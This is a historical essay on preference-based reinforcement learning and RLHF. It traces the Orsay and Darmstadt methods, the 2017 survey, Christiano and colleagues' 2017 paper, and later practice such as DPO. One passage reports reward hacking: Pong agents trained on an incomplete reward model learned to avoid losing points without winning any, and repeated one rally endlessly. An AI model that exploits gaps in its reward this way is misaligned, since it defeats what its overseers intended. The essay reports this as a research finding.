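These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated expert had a hand-designed target policy and judged the clips by the same distance measure that the system assumed. A real person may have a goal but no particular policy in mind. Someone who wants a robot to avoid an obstacle may not care whether it passes on the left or the right, but under this model the two routes are far apart and only one can match the target. A utility function can give both routes the same high score.

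### From competing methods to a joint one

The European groups met in Prague in September 2013 at *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback*, a workshop on learning without numerical rewards. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag presented *Interactive Robot Education* there. In her talk, *AI, ML, RL, Rewards, Energy, Values*, Sebag contrasted AI's founding ambition, to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, with the earlier idea of educating a machine. Wirth and Fürnkranz noted in their preliminary survey for the workshop, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that researchers had not agreed on how to define a preference.

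Three years later, the Darmstadt researchers Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) adopted the Orsay approach to learning from preferences in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They derived their utility function from the Orsay papers, whose methods they considered among the most efficient then known. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the utility function, improves the policy, collects new runs and requests a new preference. The utility function serves as the reward for a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Unlike Programming by Feedback, the algorithm needs no model of the environment and no batch of trial runs collected beforehand.

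It also drops the expected utility of selection. Each round, the system makes ten runs, with some randomness in the policy, and shows the one with the highest estimated utility alongside the best so far. On the grid world from the 2014 French paper, with a program again supplying the preferences, this learned faster than Programming by Feedback. The three concluded that elaborate ways of choosing questions might be unnecessary, but the comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two methods also differ in how they estimate utility and improve the policy.

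### The 2017 survey

Akrour had by then moved to Darmstadt, and he became the second author of the field's first full survey, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017). The other authors were Wirth, Fürnkranz and Gerhard Neumann, but not Sebag. The four submitted it in December 2016, before the paper by Christiano and colleagues appeared, and revised it in November 2017, so they must have added that paper during revision. They wrote as insiders, classifying their own work along with everyone else's.

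Their formal setting replaces the reward function with ρ, the probability that the expert prefers one trajectory to another. The system never sees ρ itself, only a list of answers drawn from it. The rest is standard: a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting situation and for what each action leads to, and a discount factor. For a single answer in which the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

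Pr(τ₁ under π) − Pr(τ₂ under π).

A good policy tends to produce what the expert liked and avoid what they disliked. The system adds up a penalty for each of the expert's answers that the policy does not fit.

The survey sorts methods by what they learn from the answers. Some infer a policy directly. Others learn a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the expert would prefer in a given situation, and the rest learn a utility function. Of the 15 entries in its overview table, 11 learn a utility function. The main methods compare as follows:

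| Method | What it learns | What the expert compares | How it improves the policy | Special requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Policy | Trajectories | Samples likely policies | Policy with adjustable parameters; simulator that can start anywhere |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Preference model | Actions | Takes the top-ranked action | Separate actions; simulator that can start anywhere |
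| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 and 2012 | Utility function | Trajectories | Evolutionary search | Policy with adjustable parameters |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Utility function | Trajectories | Reinforcement learning or evolutionary search | Runs collected in advance, or a policy with adjustable parameters |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Utility function | Trajectories | Reinforcement learning | None listed |
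| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Utility function | Trajectories | Deep reinforcement learning | None listed |

The French papers and the 2017 deep-learning paper thus belong to the same family of methods. In the survey, Wirth and colleagues explain that the main advantage of this family is that once the system has a utility function, it can score new trajectories without asking the expert. Comparing whole trajectories is also easier for the expert than comparing actions, which requires knowing where each action will lead. But the system then has to work out which parts of a trajectory led the expert to prefer it.

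Methods that learn a utility function deal with this in two main ways. Some score only the run as a whole, while others score each step and add up the results, so the utility function can serve as a reward. The survey puts the 2012 French paper in the first group, and the 2014 paper and the work of Christiano and colleagues in the second. It lists the 2011 paper in both. This may be an oversight, but it fits the method, which learned something like a reward but never used it as one.

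The formulas for learning from an answer are also closely related. They depend on d, the amount by which the preferred run outscores the other under the current utility function. The 2011 and 2012 French methods impose a penalty of max(0, 1 − d). Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which in the survey's notation gives the probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), and their penalty is minus the logarithm of this probability. With the scale m set to 1, the penalty for a badly misranked pair, with d = −2, is 3 under the French formula and 2.1 under the later one. For a correctly ranked pair, with d = 1, the penalties are 0 and 0.3. Both formulas therefore push the scores in the same direction, but the later penalty never reaches zero.

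The methods differ more in how they choose questions. The French methods search for a run that will be informative about the expert. Christiano and colleagues take whatever runs the current policy produces and select pairs on which several copies of the utility function disagree. The methods also differ in when they ask. The 2014 French method finishes optimising its choice of run before each question, which saves the expert's time but wastes computation early on, when the utility estimate is still poor. The 2011 and 2012 methods stop the search early and ask, as do Christiano and colleagues. Nobody had compared all these strategies, and Wirth and colleagues considered the problem unsolved.

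The 2017 survey found that published results were generally hard to compare, because researchers used different tasks or different versions of the same task. On standard test problems, methods typically needed between 5 and 40 preferences, while Christiano and colleagues needed at least several hundred for more complex tasks. A chess program that Wirth and Fürnkranz trained on annotated games came close to a hand-written evaluation function. Its best results took 2.12 million preferences, even though it described each position with only 15 features.

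The 2017 survey presents the need for either a great many preferences or a good set of features as the field's central difficulty. Designing the features takes expertise that preferences were supposed to make unnecessary. Deep neural networks removed much of the need for hand-made features but increased the number of preferences required. The survey recommends developing methods that need fewer preferences, perhaps by starting from demonstrations and using preferences to refine the result.

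Every method that learned a utility function also assumed that all outcomes fit on a single scale, so none could represent a doctor who refuses to rank a smaller tumour against lower toxicity. All the methods gave every preference equal weight, although avoiding a disaster may matter more than choosing between two acceptable runs. Comparing runs that begin in different situations remained an open problem, because the expert might be reacting to a lucky start rather than to the policy. For more complex behaviour, the authors recommended drawing on recent advances in deep reinforcement learning, as Christiano and colleagues had just done.

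## What "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" kept and changed

The deep-learning paper that Wirth and colleagues added to their survey was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano's team used people's choices between pairs of short clips to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as APRIL and Programming by Feedback, and they claimed scale as their contribution. They also put the 2011 French paper first in a chronological list of ten works on learning from human ratings or rankings.

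"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" keeps the 2011 loop, in which a score learned from comparisons guides the search for better behaviour. Its use of two short clips for each question closely follows Wilson and colleagues. Unlike Wilson's group, the 2017 group did not rely on restarting the simulator in a chosen situation, so the two clips usually began differently. The older method, APRIL, was more ambitious in choosing which questions to ask. The 2017 group cited it when they wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information in the answer, but they left this to future work.

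### The "hand-coded" features

Christiano and colleagues distinguished their work from that of the Orsay group, which they said had worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where it could assume that the reward was linear in "hand-coded features". They were right about the linearity, and "hand-coded" is a fair description of the features in Programming by Feedback. For the cartpole, for example, Akrour and colleagues described each run with nine bell-shaped functions of the pole's angle and speed, which somebody had to set up.

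APRIL, by contrast, got its features by clustering the agent's own sensor and motor readings, and Akrour and colleagues stressed that this description needed no domain knowledge. A person chose the clustering rule, but nobody decided which situations were worth distinguishing. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) still apply the label to features that they attribute to clustering in the same sentence.

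The correction matters for the history because the swarm work aimed partly to do without expert features. The old method was still not scalable, though. The Atari reward model took in four successive screens of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, far more than the clustering could handle.

### A network and a constant rate of error

In place of a list of weights, Christiano and colleagues used a neural network that takes a situation and an action and returns a score. For the robots it was small, with two layers of 64 units. For Atari it had four layers that scan the screens for visual patterns, so it learned its own features from the pixels. This network is the reward model. A clip's total R is the sum of the scores of its time steps, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two totals into a probability:

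P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the answers people gave.

Robot runs A and B from the 2011 example scored −0.7 and 0.3. If these are the summed rewards of two clips, the formula gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues also assumed people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers that probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71.

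This adjustment matters a good deal when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, the plain formula puts the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 22,000. If a wrong answer occurs anyway, the penalty in training is about 10, and reducing it will distort the network's other scores. With the random answers included, the chance of a mistake never falls below 5%, and the penalty for one answer never exceeds 3.

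In the 2014 French noise model, a person confuses similar options but makes no errors once the gap between them is large enough. The later model also allows for someone pressing the wrong key, which seems the safer assumption about contractors working through hundreds of pairs.

The contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The program left pairs marked "can't tell" out of the reward model's training data.

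### Training without waiting for answers

The French methods stop at each question until the person replies. The 2017 system runs three processes at the same time. One trains the policy against the current reward model, another picks pairs of clips and sends them to a person, and the third refits the reward model to all the answers so far (for Atari, only the latest 3,000). The reward therefore changes while the policy is learning from it, so the group chose policy-gradient algorithms, which improve the policy through many small adjustments and cope fairly well with such changes.

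An Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps. Each of its 5,500 questions showed two clips of 25 steps, so together they covered at most 275,000 steps, or about half a per cent of the training. The 2011 robots had also practised mostly unobserved, guided by a learned score.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used a cruder rule to choose its questions. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and used three copies of the reward model, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, to predict the person's choice. It kept the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. This rule does not consider how good the behaviour is. Suppose the copies give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that the person will prefer the first of two crashes, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 that the person will prefer the first of two promising runs. The program will ask about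 the crashes, although the answer may do little to improve the policy. Expected utility of selection would favour a run that might beat the best one so far.

In his 2024 talk, Akrour counted this rule among the "main concessions" that Christiano and colleagues made to bring preference learning to deep networks. The other two were taking clips from whatever the policy happened to do, which may lack variety, and relying on three networks to measure uncertainty. He said such concessions are hard to avoid because searching for the most useful run means solving a reinforcement-learning problem before every question, which can take hours or days with deep networks.

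Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks, picking questions at random worked better than their rule of choosing by disagreement. Akrour's talk reports that Hu and colleagues (2024) later did better than existing deep methods by choosing at random among the agent's most recent runs, with a single reward model. Both results count against choosing by disagreement, but they do not show that the French criterion would fail at this scale, because neither experiment tried it.

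The clips lasted one to two seconds. Showing only short clips is a simple way to address the Orsay group's earlier problem of identifying which part of a long run a person had reacted to. On the robot tasks, performance got worse when the 2017 group used single frames instead. Longer clips gave the system more information in total but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip. The group chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time began to increase linearly with clip length. In the game Qbert, the clips may still have been too short to follow, and the agent that learned from human answers never got past the first level.

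### What the answers bought

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Mostly close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear progress on most, better than the true reward on Enduro, failure on Qbert |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Lands upright and repeats |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
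| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | Stays level for much of the time |

Contractors answered in three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. The backflip took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French papers with less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short. The comparison of human time can only be rough, since a program answered most of the questions in the French papers.

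Real people took part on a much larger scale than in the French experiments, but each result with human answers comes from a single run. The researchers themselves judged two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. The contractors followed instructions rather than their own tastes. For the Hopper robot, they were to prefer movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker, which a programmer could have written as a reward. The backflip is a better test because the researchers could not see how to write a reward for it.

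Agents sometimes learned more from people's answers than from the official score. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes anyone and so earns little reward. The contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained on the score. The instruction to prefer an upright posture had a similar effect for a four-legged robot.

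In the most important test, the group asked all its questions at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what the model had missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The Orsay group's weights also captured only part of the goal, and the Pong agents show what happens when a strong optimiser pursues such a score without further correction.

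For an Atari run, the group estimated that computing cost about $25 and the human comparisons about $36, at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. The French work had the opposite priority and used more computation to reduce the number of comparisons.

### One user or many

The two papers differed in their aims as well as their priorities. In the APRIL paper, Akrour and colleagues wanted to learn a competent policy from a couple of dozen answers given by one expert training a robot. They called an accurate model of the expert's preferences only a means to that end.

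Christiano and colleagues cited a larger concern, that AI systems might pursue objectives at odds with human values. They hoped their method would help put powerful systems "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Jan Leike, one of the co-authors, turned this into a research programme the following year. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning a reward model from a user's feedback and training an agent on it. They based the programme on the assumptions that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The second assumption is close to the argument the Orsay group had made for using preferences instead of demonstrations.

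Leike and colleagues suggested that when a task is too complex for a person to judge unaided, agents trained this way could help the person judge the next agent. They cited APRIL and Programming by Feedback among the earlier work on trajectory preferences. They kept the French work's setting of one agent and one user, and explicitly set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences.

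Language models made that question hard to avoid. In the usual procedure, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from many such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often one called PPO, then trains the language model to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

on average over prompts x and answers y. Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, and π₀ is the model before this stage. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were, and β sets how strongly. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which people's judgments are informative, a protection the Pong agents lacked.

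Annotators now usually judge a complete answer, as the Orsay group's expert judged a complete run, so it is again uncertain which part decided the judgment.

The annotators' judgments usually go into one reward model. If 60% of them prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the model scores the blunt answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 higher. The gap would be the same if a single annotator chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. The model therefore can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, and training pushes the language model towards bluntness for everybody.

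### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

The reward model is no longer essential. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), so the comparisons train the language model without a separate reward model. Akrour grouped DPO with the 2012 method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, since both go from preferences to a policy without a reward in between, and grouped Programming by Feedback with Christiano and colleagues. By this grouping, part of current practice is closer to the German branch of the early work than to the French one.

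The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both routes, along with several variants of DPO and methods that take some of the judgments from an AI system. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also uses synthetic data and rewards that a program can verify, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Such problems do not present the difficulty that prompted the French research, which was that nobody could write down the goal.

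The purpose has also shifted. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people in the field mostly use these methods to improve a model's performance on specific skills, and seldom measure how well the model matches particular values. Some researchers work on serving different populations or individual users, but as a separate line of research.

Akrour is still mainly interested in individual users. His current project applies preference learning to farming, where an agent decides when to plant, water and fertilise a crop. The right compromise depends on the farmer. In his talk, he called the 500 or more answers that deep methods need "an unrealistic amount of feedback". He also pointed out that Christiano and colleagues had spread the questions over several contractors, which is unsuitable for learning what one person wants.

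At the contractors' pace, 500 answers would take 25 to 40 minutes, so the objection is weaker than it sounds for a task that fits into two-second clips. A farmer comparing the outcomes of whole growing seasons could hardly answer that fast. As a remedy, Akrour returns to his thesis and proposes making deep reinforcement learning reliable and efficient enough to search for informative questions again.

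### Who gets the credit

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the early work its fullest acknowledgment. They trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which they say the Orsay group and Cheng and colleagues introduced independently in 2011. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the survey and the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues. By their account, the name RLHF came later, in language-model papers of 2021 and 2022, and at first meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning. They now treat RLHF as the broader term, covering corrections, advice and comments in plain language as well as comparisons.

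The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues covers only methods in which the agent can continue without waiting for the person, which they consider key to making RLHF practical. The method in the French papers waited for every answer, so it would not qualify. The survey also mentions a narrower use of "preference-based" for methods that learn a policy directly. That definition would exclude the French papers, even though they helped found the field.

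Other publications mostly credit Sebag's work indirectly, through a 2017 survey that Akrour co-wrote. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, attribute the early work on control to Christiano and colleagues and to this survey. Lambert's textbook begins its history with TAMER, treats *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* as the main reference, and refers readers to the survey for earlier work. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also refers readers to the survey and describes its methods as "prior to RLHF".

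*SP3O* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from clips without a reward model, does cite the 2011 French paper. It adds that many methods before 2017 depended on restrictive assumptions: discrete situations and actions, a fully parametric policy, or a known model of how the world responds. APRIL fits this description poorly. It set doses on a continuous scale in the cancer problem, and its search didn't need a model of how the world responds. Its policies were neural networks, which are parametric, but so were those of Christiano and colleagues. APRIL was limited more by the size of its networks, which had only 37 weights for the mountain car and 397 for the cancer treatment.

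*RLNVR* (2025), a paper on training with unverified rewards, calls RLHF "pioneered by Christiano et al." and credits them with demonstrating that a system could learn human preferences from comparisons instead of absolute ratings. Christiano and colleagues had cited the Orsay group's earlier work on learning preferences from comparisons.
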